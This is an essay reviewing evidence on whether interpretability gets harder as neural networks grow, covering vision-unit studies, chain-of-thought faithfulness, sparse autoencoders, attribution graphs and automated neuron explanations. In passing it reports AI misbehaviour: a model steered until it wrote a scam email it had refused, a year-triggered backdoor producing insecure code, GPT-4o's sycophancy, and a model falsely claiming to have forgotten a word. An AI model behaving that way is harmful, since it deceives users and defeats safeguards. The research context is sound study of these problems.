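Another reason for optimism is the *convergence hypothesis*, which holds that larger networks increasingly arrive at the same internal representations. If so, researchers could reuse much of their explanation of one model when they study the next. As a hint of this, Hubinger mentions Olah's team's finding that many different image networks detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combine the two. The finding shows some sharing between networks, but not that sharing increases with size.

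### Models small enough to read in full

The prediction of steady decline assumes that people understand bigger models less well. Researchers have tested this on models people can read in full, such as decision trees and lists of if-then rules. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) reviews these experiments, whose results seem to contradict each other.

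Huysmans and colleagues found in 2011 that people who worked with larger models answered questions less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence. In 2016, Piltaver and colleagues found a clear relationship between the complexity of decision trees and how well people understood them. But when Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students in 2011 which of two models was more comprehensible, the answer depended on the subject. The students favoured larger models of labour data, which they were expected to know something about, and smaller models for prescribing contact lenses, where no such knowledge was expected. In 1993, Kononenko found that medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred explanations that gave a weight to every attribute of the patient.

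In their own experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues showed crowd workers 158 pairs of rules, each with a shorter and a longer rule that covered a similar number of cases, and asked which was more plausible. For example, one rule might call a mushroom edible because it smells of anise, while the other listed its gill size, stalk surface, number of rings and spore colour. Across 1,002 judgments, workers showed no preference for short rules in any of the four subjects. They tended to prefer longer rules about mushrooms (a correlation of 0.37) and the quality of life in cities (0.20), and length made no clear difference for traffic accidents or films.

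Part of the preference for longer rules came from a misunderstanding of "and". In everyday English, "friends and colleagues" means everyone in either group, but "and" in a rule means that both conditions must hold. When the researchers screened a new group of workers for understanding this, the preference disappeared for rules about cities but persisted for those about mushrooms.

Most of the contradiction arises because the experiments measured different things. Huysmans and colleagues tested how well people could use a model, and people did worse with larger ones. In the experiments that favoured larger models, people were asked which model they found more convincing or felt they understood. A longer explanation can easily be both more convincing and harder to apply. Someone who has to catch a model's mistakes must be able to apply the explanation, so the performance tests are more relevant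 here, and they support the prediction of decline. But they concern models that people read in full, which nobody does with a modern network.

### Single units in image networks

Researchers can sample parts from networks of different sizes and test whether those from larger networks are harder to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) is the most thorough experiment of this kind with human participants. Many image networks are *convolutional*, meaning they slide small pattern detectors across the picture. The researchers treated each detector's output as one *unit*.

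There were two reasons to hope that scale would make networks easier to explain. A larger network has more units, so it has less need to store several features in the same unit. Networks trained on more data had also begun to make decisions that resembled people's, perhaps because they relied on features that people also use.

The study covered nine networks, from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is the clearest network on Olah's list. Some of the nine differed mainly in width, depth or training. Their training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images.

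Each trial tested whether a person could work out what one unit responds to:

1. The participant saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly.
2. Two new photographs appeared, one of which activated the unit strongly and the other weakly.
3. The participant chose the photograph that they thought activated the unit more.

Guessing would be right half the time. Together, more than 1,900 people judged 767 randomly chosen units, and about 76,000 of their responses passed the quality checks.

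When the examples were ordinary photographs, people chose correctly about 80 percent of the time for every network. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and no network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was nearly a decade old. The newest designs scored slightly worse. The networks' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60 to 85 percent, but the more accurate ones were no easier to interpret, and neither were those whose decisions were more like people's.

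The researchers also tried *feature visualisations*, which are synthetic images adjusted by a program to activate a unit as strongly as possible. These helped people less than photographs did, and helped even less in the more accurate networks. This decline may be real, but the method could also be responsible. Earlier researchers had tuned it mostly on GoogLeNet, and although Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted its most important settings for each network, they couldn't revisit every choice. One ResNet-50, given extra training to withstand deliberately misleading images, scored significantly higher with synthetic images than the ordinary ResNet-50, so in this case training changed how interpretable the units were without a change in design.

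A score of 80 percent overstates how well people understood the units, because the new photographs came from the extremes of each unit's range, which made the task as easy as possible. When Zimmermann and colleagues used photographs from around the 99th percentile, performance fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. People could often recognise what activated a unit most strongly without understanding how it behaved the rest of the time. The researchers ran this harder version on only two networks, both variants of ResNet-50, so the results don't show whether the problem gets worse with size.

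The averages can also hide differences between layers. In two networks trained on the 400-million-image collection, later layers were easier to interpret than earlier ones. This pattern was much weaker when the same designs were trained on the smaller set. More data may have made some layers easier to interpret and others harder.

The experiment also assumes that a network stores each feature in a single unit. If larger networks spread their features across many units, the experiment would miss those features, even though they might be easy to understand once separated. The experiment doesn't test whether anyone can follow how the units work together to produce an answer.

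Bigger networks scored better in an older, automated comparison. *Network Dissection* (2017), by David Bau and colleagues, compared what units responded to with images in which people had labelled every object. ResNet's units matched human concepts best, followed by those of VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This agrees with Olah's impression that GoogLeNet was clearer than AlexNet, but conflicts with the human experiment on whether the improvement continued. I give more weight to the human experiment there, because matching a label doesn't establish that a person can predict what the unit will do.

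### Heat maps

A heat map colours each part of an image by how much it influenced the network's answer. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested whether larger networks produce better heat maps. They used 11 models from three families, with 7 million to 303 million parameters, and five ways of making heat maps. The images were chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, chest X-rays of people with a collapsed lung, and photographs of pets. Each dataset came with *masks*, which are outlines of the infected area, the collapsed lung or the animal.

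If the mask covers 9,000 pixels, one of the two scores is the share of the heat map's 9,000 hottest pixels that fall inside the mask. The other score also uses negative values, which mark evidence against the answer, and is higher when they fall outside the mask.

Of the 90 comparisons between network sizes, which covered three families, three datasets, five methods and two scores, 48 showed no statistically significant difference. The largest network scored best in 11, and a smaller one matched or beat it in the other 31. The differences were mostly negligible or small. The largest network therefore won 26 percent of the significant comparisons. Because each family had between two and four sizes, it would have won between a quarter and a half of them by chance if size were irrelevant.

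The direction of the effect could even depend on the explanation method. On the COVID-19 images, the share of hot pixels inside the mask rose from 22 percent in the smallest DenseNet to 32 percent in the largest when the researchers used Grad-CAM. When they used simple saliency maps, which measure how sensitive the answer is to each pixel, the share fell from 28 to 27 percent between the same two networks.

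Pretraining, or training a network on a large general dataset before the task itself, didn't help consistently either. Of 60 comparisons, pretrained networks did better in 15, networks trained from scratch matched or beat them in another 15, and 30 showed no significant difference. One of the pretrained networks failed to finish learning two of the three tasks, so some of these comparisons mean little.

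The lack of an effect is limited evidence that larger networks are no harder to explain, because the scores were often close to what a random heat map would get. A random map would put about 18 percent of its hottest pixels inside an average COVID-19 mask, and the real maps put 20 to 38 percent there. For collapsed lungs, where the masks are tiny, a random map would get about 1.4 percent and the real ones got 0.9 to 3.3 percent. The score that uses negative values was even less informative. For three of the five methods, it stayed within 0.005 of the 0.5 that a random map would receive, so 27 of the 90 comparisons could hardly have detected an effect of network size.

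The larger networks also had little room to learn more complicated functions than the smaller ones. Within each family, the largest had at most four times as many parameters as the smallest, and nearly all the networks performed almost perfectly on the COVID-19 and pet images. If a larger network has learned roughly the same function as a smaller one, the compression argument gives no reason to expect it to be harder to explain.

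Finally, a mask shows where the disease is, which may not be the part of the image the network used. Suppose a network identifies sick patients from a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays. A faithful heat map would highlight the corner and score zero, while a misleading one that highlighted the lungs would score well. Cedro and Chlebus suspect that their networks used evidence outside the masks when detecting collapsed lungs. A low score can therefore mean either that the heat map is wrong or that it correctly shows a network using the wrong evidence, and this measure can't distinguish the two.

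### Written reasoning

The text that a language model writes before its answer is its *chain of thought*, and it often looks like an account of how the model reached the answer. *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?* (Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues, 2024) compared such explanations from three sizes of Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. The models answered yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. Each model wrote ten explanations per question, and the researchers kept the one that best fitted the question and the answer, based partly on the model's own rating.

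They then ran four tests. For example, a model might be asked "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" and explain that Aristotle died more than two thousand years before anyone built one. Rewording this explanation shouldn't change the answer. Inserting a mistake, such as "Aristotle died in 1998", should change it if the model relies on what it wrote. If someone edits the question so that the right answer changes, the new explanation should mention the edit. Finally, a good explanation should help a much smaller model learn to answer the questions.

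| Test | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changes after rewording | 3.79% | 4.1% | 1.2% | Lower |
| Explanation ignores an edit to the question | 7.81% | 4.38% | 3.81% | Lower |
| Answer changes after an inserted mistake | 70.62% | 69.62% | 61.24% | Higher |
| Benefit to a smaller model (score) | 15.97 | 6.16 | 16.97 | Higher |

The largest model did best on three tests and worst on the one with inserted mistakes. The middle model did worse than the smallest on three of the four. Three models and one set of questions are not enough to establish a trend in either direction.

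But the exception matters because the mistake test comes closest to measuring faithfulness. The largest model kept its original answer 39 percent of the time when the researchers corrupted its reasoning, compared with 29 percent for the smallest. Yeo and colleagues connect lower scores on this test with better performance at the task. This is plausible because a model that already knows the answer doesn't need its written reasoning. In that case, the reasoning didn't produce the answer, however sensible it looks. Larger models could rely less on their written explanations even as those explanations become more consistent and more useful to readers.

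How the researchers chose an explanation mattered at least as much as model size. When they picked at random among the explanations that led to the largest model's most common answer, rewording changed the answer 6.1 percent of the time, a higher rate than either smaller model had with the better selection method. They also report that the smallest model with the better selection method gave more interpretable explanations than the largest model with other ways of prompting. All four tests cover only the text and its effect on the answer, not what the model computes without writing it down.

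### Which predictions hold up

These results count against a steep decline, at least for single units in image networks. ConvNeXt-B has thirteen times as many parameters as GoogLeNet. If people's accuracy fell by ten percentage points with every tenfold increase in size, it would have dropped from 80 percent to about 69, and the experiment would probably have detected that. Differences in design could easily mask a slower decline. A loss of three points per tenfold increase would be hard to notice across these nine networks, but if it continued up to the size of Kimi K3, accuracy would be down to about 63 percent. That extrapolation is only illustrative, since K3 is a different kind of network and has over 30,000 times as many parameters as ConvNeXt-B, but it shows how little a flat result among small networks rules out. There are also some signs of decline in the synthetic images, the mistake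 test and OpenAI's automated explanations of neurons in language models, whose scores fell with model size.

Olah's curve predicts that image networks stronger than InceptionV1 should be clearer, but in these experiments people found none that were. The networks whose decisions were most like people's weren't easier to interpret either, which counts against the defence that newer networks are already past the curve's peak and use alien concepts. If the peak can be moved after the results are in, the curve also doesn't predict much. The early part of the curve, where very simple models give way to confusing ones, is still plausible, but none of these experiments on networks tested it.

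The convergence hypothesis remains open, because none of these experiments compared the representations of different networks. Even if larger networks converge, the shared representations might be equally hard for people to read. Researchers would still have to explain them, though only once rather than separately for each network.

The experiments on image networks best fit the prediction that size has no effect on explainability, partly because some of the measures could barely detect an effect. But even if size doesn't affect how hard each part of a network is to explain, a larger network has more parts, so explaining all of it is still harder. A commenter on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* suggests that as a model becomes more capable, people could understand more of it in total but a smaller share of it.

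Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that using human judgments to test all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000, or $3.60 each. At that price, testing the 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet would cost more than $100 million. The tests would measure how well people can recognise each feature, but researchers would still have to work out how the features combine to produce an answer.

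## How much of the largest models can be explained today?

Researchers can name millions of features inside a commercial language model and trace some of the steps behind some of its answers, but nobody has come close to explaining an entire model. Testing every part by hand would take too much work, so most of this research relies on sparse autoencoders, which search for features automatically.

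### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder learns from the activations of a model that has already finished training:

1. Researchers run the model on a large collection of text and record its activations at one layer. Each token gives a list of numbers, x.
2. An *encoder* turns x into a strength for each of F features, where F is much larger than the length of x.
3. A *decoder* multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, which is a fixed pattern of activations, and adds up the results. The sum, x̂, is an imitation of x.
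4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder so that x̂ resembles x while the total strength of the features stays low.

For their work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used a loss that amounts to

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert,\qquad \hat{x}=b+\sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

averaged over many tokens. Here fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction and b is a constant. The first term of the loss measures the reconstruction error. The other is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero, and the researchers choose its weight, λ. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could shrink the penalty for free by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

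For example, suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary has three directions of length 1: (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for dogs and (0.6, 0.8) for contract law. Both "3 French plus 4 dogs" and "5 contract law" rebuild x exactly. If λ is 1, the penalty is 7 for the first and 5 for the second. Training favours contract law because the penalty is lower for shorter descriptions, but nobody has checked that the model treats this text as contract law.

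The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. For example, lowering the strength of the contract law feature from 5 to 4.5 adds 0.25 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.5. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* by dropping the penalty. Their encoder keeps only the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

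Researchers interpret a feature by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and proposing a label. They can then test the label by changing the feature's strength. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet normally refused to write an email asking someone for money, but it wrote one requesting $1,000,000 when Templeton and colleagues held a "scam email" feature at ten times its maximum strength.

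A feature's label can score well on a common automated test and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word *stop*" scores well because it covers every case where the feature is active, even though it also covers many where it isn't. They warn that this problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose features are more specific.

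### Two attempts on commercial models

Until 2024, researchers had used sparse autoencoders mainly on small language models. That May, Templeton and colleagues published results from three sparse autoencoders trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and they accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the activations. The features were significantly easier to interpret than neurons in a comparison of 100 random examples of each.

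About 65 percent of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 12 million were live, so Amodei's count of over 30 million appears to include the dead ones. Having people test the live features would cost about $43 million at the price Zimmermann and colleagues estimated.

Even the largest dictionary lacked features for some facts the model could state. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them. They thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model contains.

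A month later, Gao and colleagues published a dictionary of 16 million features for one layer of GPT-4. Only 7 percent of the features were dead. To measure how much of the model's ability the features captured, they replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the rest of GPT-4 run as usual. It then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of the computation used to train GPT-4.

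The same autoencoder scores 98.2 percent by a more common measure, which uses as its baseline a GPT-4 whose activations at that layer are all set to zero. That model predicts text so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. The 10 percent figure is more informative, because an explanation built from these features can't account for abilities that GPT-4 loses when it has to rely on those features. But it doesn't mean that people understood a tenth of GPT-4, because OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that many of the features activate with no clear pattern.

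Gao and colleagues also tested whether the size of the language model matters by training autoencoders on a series of models that shared GPT-4's design and training setup but differed in size. With the number of active features held constant, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and adding features reduced the error more slowly. This is more direct evidence that explanation gets harder with size than any of the experiments on image networks, although the tests measured how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations, not how well people understood the result.

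### Why rare concepts cost so much

Templeton and colleagues looked for features dedicated to particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Whether a dictionary had such a feature depended mostly on how often the concept appeared in the training data. The chance of having one passed 50 percent when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. To find a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens, researchers would therefore probably need about a billion live features.

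They also need more text. If a concept has frequency p and the autoencoder must see it c times to learn it, training takes about c/p tokens. The computing needed for each token rises in proportion to the number of features, which is about 1/p, so

$$\text{cost}\ \propto\ \frac{1}{p}\times\frac{c}{p}=\frac{c}{p^2}$$

Finding a concept that is ten times rarer takes about a hundred times as much compute. Going from 12 million live features to a billion would take about 7,000 times as much. Gao and colleagues found that the amount of text required grows more slowly than this estimate assumes, which would lower the multiple to about 1,500. But they say the slower growth can't continue indefinitely, because each feature would eventually get almost no training examples.

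Their results for GPT-4 show the same diminishing returns. They fitted a formula to the reconstruction error, on a scale where 1 is the error from always guessing the average activation. With 128 features active at a time, it works out at roughly

$$\text{error}(n)\approx 0.18+2.1\,n^{-0.22}$$

where n is the size of the dictionary. For 16 million features the error is about 0.23. Making the dictionary 23 times larger would bring it down only to about 0.20, and no dictionary would get it below 0.18. Predictions far beyond the sizes they tested are uncertain, and some of the remaining error may be noise that an explanation can safely ignore.

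OpenAI estimated that fully mapping a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding every feature in every layer of Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more computing than training the model had. They called this untenable and said the field needed far more efficient algorithms. Larger models presumably also encode more rare facts, and if so, the features still to be found will take the most computing to find.

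However, a complete dictionary may be the wrong goal. A model doesn't need a dedicated feature for New York City if it can combine "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". The number of features also depends on the dictionary. One "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet became two in the next and eleven in the largest. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes a related case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a family of features tracks how many characters the current line contains. Each feature covers a different range of positions, and the model uses the underlying curve to predict line breaks. A person would describe this as one quantity, the length of the line so far. A billion features might therefore need far fewer than a billion explanations, but nobody knows how many.

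### Tracing one answer

A list of features at one layer doesn't show how the model computes them or what it does with them. In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used *attribution graphs* to follow individual answers through Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that contributed to one output and their effects on each other.

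Every layer of a transformer has an *attention* part, which moves information between tokens, and an *MLP* part, whose neurons process each token separately. The method replaces the MLP neurons with features:

1. Researchers train a *cross-layer transcoder*. A sparse autoencoder imitates activations, whereas a transcoder imitates what the MLPs do to them. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features across all layers.
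2. They run a prompt through a *replacement model*, in which the transcoder does the work of the MLPs. They copy the attention patterns from the original model and add corrections that cancel the transcoder's errors.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
4. They discard weak connections, label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
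5. They test the resulting story by changing those features in the original model.

Step 3 is simple because the researchers also hold the model's normalisation factors fixed, which makes the contributions add up linearly. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the version for transcoders that write to a single layer. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is

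$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,(d_s^{\top} J\, e_t)$$

where aₛ is the strength of the source, dₛ is the direction it writes, J is the fixed effect of everything in between, and eₜ is the pattern that the target responds to. If "Dallas" has a strength of 4 and the bracket equals 0.5, then "Dallas" adds 2 to the input of "Texas".

Lindsey and colleagues tested the Dallas example by suppressing the "Texas" features and activating the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the intermediate step is real, because they made the change in the original model. The graph also showed a shortcut operating alongside the two-step route, so "Dallas, so Texas, so Austin" is an incomplete account.

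In another example, the model had to continue a poem whose first line ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. Suppressing these features at that point changed the last word of the second line, but suppressing them at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found such planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the features needed to detect planning.

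Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts themselves, and they say even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, so the estimate doesn't measure how much of the model they can explain.

The corrections in step 2 also make the graphs look more complete than they are. Barez and colleagues explain that these corrections let the replacement model match the original's activations exactly, but only on the prompt in question. If the transcoder reproduces a layer badly, the corrections make up the difference, and nobody can interpret them. The graphs also don't explain attention patterns. A graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to a later word, but not why the model attended to "Dallas".

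Every graph also takes skilled human work, because someone has to decide what the features mean and which ones belong together. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their interface takes time to master. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits its graphs to the 7,500 most influential features because larger graphs fit poorly in memory, but even that is far more than a person can read for each answer. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) therefore use language models for part of the labelling. In the second, the model groups only the 50 most influential features.

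### What later work has added

Researchers outside Anthropic can now make attribution graphs, but often only for small models. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) re-examines the poetry result in four open models with 0.6 billion to about 2 billion parameters. Its search of one dictionary of 426,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, found 287 usable features for rhyming words, covering only 98 words. An experiment on planned rhymes can test only the words that the dictionary contains.

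*Risk and Refusal* (2026) studied how chatbots respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. The researchers could not make graphs for the models in the main evaluation, which lacked either public weights or compatible transcoders, so they used three much smaller models instead. One of those had no transcoder either, and they analysed its responses with a different model from the same family. They say the graphs show which concepts recur, not what caused the responses. Kimi K3 has about a thousand times as many parameters as the largest of the three.

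Researchers have made more progress on long texts. A standard graph explains a single token, but *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) averages activations over a whole turn of a conversation. The test used 12 paragraphs of instructions and eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph. For example, "What is 347 multiplied by 28?" was aimed at a paragraph about solving mathematics step by step. In every case, the relevant paragraph had a larger share of the influence than it had with a neutral question. But anyone who read the instructions could have picked the right paragraph, so the test doesn't show that the method would reveal an unexpected influence.

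Other recent work questions how much the dictionaries add. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", based on two models with 4 billion parameters. It counts a feature as a neuron if the patterns the feature reads and writes both closely match those of a single neuron. In Claude 3 Sonnet, however, 82 percent of sampled features had no neuron whose activity correlated with theirs by more than 0.3, which suggested that the autoencoder had found something that inspecting neurons would miss. Both findings can be true, because they concern different models and different kinds of dictionary. But attribution graphs use transcoders, so some of their features may be no easier to understand than the neurons they replaced.

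### The dispute over the record

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that researchers should expect mechanistic interpretability to fail. They doubt that anyone could explain the behaviour of an advanced model, whose parameters fill terabytes, in a paragraph or so of under a kilobyte. If that were possible, they suggest, developers could probably have built a much simpler model.

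This argument has the same weakness as the compression argument it repeats. A short explanation of a mechanism doesn't need to contain enough information to rebuild the model, as the example of the memorised birth years showed.

Their stronger argument is that summaries lose the unusual cases, where many of the risks arise. The results on rare concepts support this, because a dictionary with 12 million live features will probably have no dedicated feature for something mentioned once in 100 million tokens. Anyone who relies on a dictionary to find problems is therefore most likely to miss the ones with rare causes, although some dangerous behaviour depends on common concepts, as when the year in the prompt triggered insecure code.

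Hendrycks and Hiscott also call the practical returns so far "roughly nonexistent". They cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, in which researchers spent months identifying the components responsible for one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components explained the model's behaviour less well. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend *representation engineering* instead, which studies patterns across many neurons. Their essay is better evidence of particular failures than of the field's overall record, because it includes only disappointing case studies and favours a method that Hendrycks helped develop.

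Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to study than living things. Complexity doesn't discourage biologists, and he thinks it shouldn't discourage AI researchers either. This is a good reason to keep trying, but it doesn't show that AI researchers will succeed, since biologists have learned a great deal without fully explaining any animal.

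Potts has better evidence that the work is useful. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus attributed a network's outputs to its inputs in a new way, and used the results to find an image classifier that beat the previous best. More recently, the discovery of *induction heads*, attention components that help a model continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for other kinds of language model. These examples contradict the claim that the research has had no returns, although they don't explain most of what the models do.

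On safety, Potts largely agrees with the critics. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, people noticed this from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without analysing its internals. Potts writes that he still has no success story to point to. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

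Amodei describes a more favourable case, in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw and several others tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But they knew there was a flaw to find, which an auditor of a new model wouldn't know.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks to pursuing narrower aims. In March it announced that it would give less priority to sparse autoencoders. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

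That result matters most when researchers already know what they want to detect, because they can collect examples and train a detector directly on the activations, without a dictionary that loses information. A dictionary is more useful for finding things that nobody thought to look for. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, it said it had, although a transformer can't do that. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the reply. When they strengthened it, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. DeepMind's comparison doesn't test this kind of discovery, and a few striking examples don't show how often dictionaries make it possible.

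### The 2027 target

Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 is sooner than Amodei's own forecast. In the same 2025 essay, he said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). He wanted it sooner because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

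Anthropic could meet the target while most of the model remained unexplained, because a detector can identify deception without showing how the model produces it.

Published results are still a long way from showing that researchers can reliably detect most of an advanced model's problems. Nobody has a list of the problems such a model might have, so nobody can tell whether a method finds most of them. Showing that a method is reliable would require known rates of missed problems and false alarms, measured on flaws that researchers hadn't planted themselves. The graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts, and when a graph gives none, an auditor can't conclude that the model has no problem.

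## Can AI systems do the explaining?

AI systems could take over much of the skilled human work that makes a large network expensive to explain. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* argued in 2023 that people can't manually inspect all the neurons in networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, but that an automated method "scales with the pace of AI development" because better models also produce better explanations.

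If AI systems did the explaining, the growth of models would help explainability as well as make it harder. This works only if explainers improve at least as fast as models become harder to explain, and if people can tell a good automated explanation from a bad one.

### Describe, simulate, score

OpenAI tried the idea on GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and used the much stronger GPT-4 as the explainer. The technical paper of the same name, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), treats one neuron at a time:

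1. GPT-4 reads passages that activate the neuron strongly, along with the activation at each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. Another copy of GPT-4, the *simulator*, sees only the description and some text. It predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
3. A program compares the predictions with the real activations and gives the description a score.

The score is usually the correlation between the two:

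$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})(a_i-\bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2\,\sum_i (a_i-\bar{a})^2}}$$

Here sᵢ is the simulated activation at token i, aᵢ is the real one, and the bars mark averages. A score of 1 means the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and a score near 0 means the description doesn't help predict the neuron's activation.

*Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) shows a GPT-2 neuron that GPT-4 described as responding to citations, in a passage that cites the Testament of Moses. Suppose that such a neuron responds only to the numbers in a citation. With invented activations for five tokens, two possible descriptions compare as follows:

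| Token | Real activation | Simulated from "citations" | Simulated from "numbers in citations" |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| quoted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moses | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 16 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

For "citations", the top of the fraction is 20 and the bottom is about 31, so the score is 0.65. The narrower description raises the top to 30 and the score to 0.97.

### What the scores showed

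OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht's class notes on this research, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), give an average score of 0.147 for layer 10. Scores were even lower in deeper layers. OpenAI counted more than 1,000 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, which it took to mean that the description accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity. A later audit put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6 percent of the total.

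OpenAI found most of the well-explained neurons uninteresting, but some neurons in GPT-2 XL were subtle. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli et al., 2024) mentions one that responded to the word "had" only where things could have turned out differently.

The trends with model size count against the argument. Atkinson and Feucht report that scores rise slowly as the explainer gets bigger and "plummet" as the explained model does. Even GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people. If both trends continued, enlarging the explainer and the explained model together would make the explanations worse each time.

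A neuron that mixes several concepts may have no good short description, so a low score doesn't prove that the explainer was weak. The researchers therefore also looked for directions spread over many neurons. Their program alternated between describing a direction and adjusting the direction to fit its description better. In layer 10, the average score rose from 0.147 to 0.718. But the program searched for directions that are easy to describe, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2 XL uses them.

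### High scores for wrong descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each, they collected sentences containing words that fitted the description, and other sentences that activated the neuron. The neurons were active on only 64 percent of the inputs that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50 percent of the inputs that activated the neurons. For example, GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to four-digit years, but the neuron responded to 1959 and not to 2003.

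These errors could leave OpenAI's score unchanged because it used only ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest passages will all contain "2000". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", there is a 99.5 percent chance that none of the five random passages contains it. The description will probably get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

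The audit was stricter than OpenAI's score in that it counted any activation above zero, so some of the inputs the descriptions missed may have activated the neuron only weakly. People who judged units in image networks also did much worse when the activations were weaker.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the effects that their descriptions implied. If a single neuron represents the year when GPT-2 XL correctly completes "The year after 2023 is", then replacing its activation with the value it has for another year should change the answer to match. They found no evidence that the neurons worked this way. The neurons may still have something to do with years, because a network that spreads the year over many neurons would also fail this test. But the result shows that an engineer can't rely on such a description to decide which neuron to change.

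OpenAI acknowledged that a description of what activates a neuron can leave its function unclear. For example, a neuron described as active at "full stops" might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences.

### Agents that run experiments

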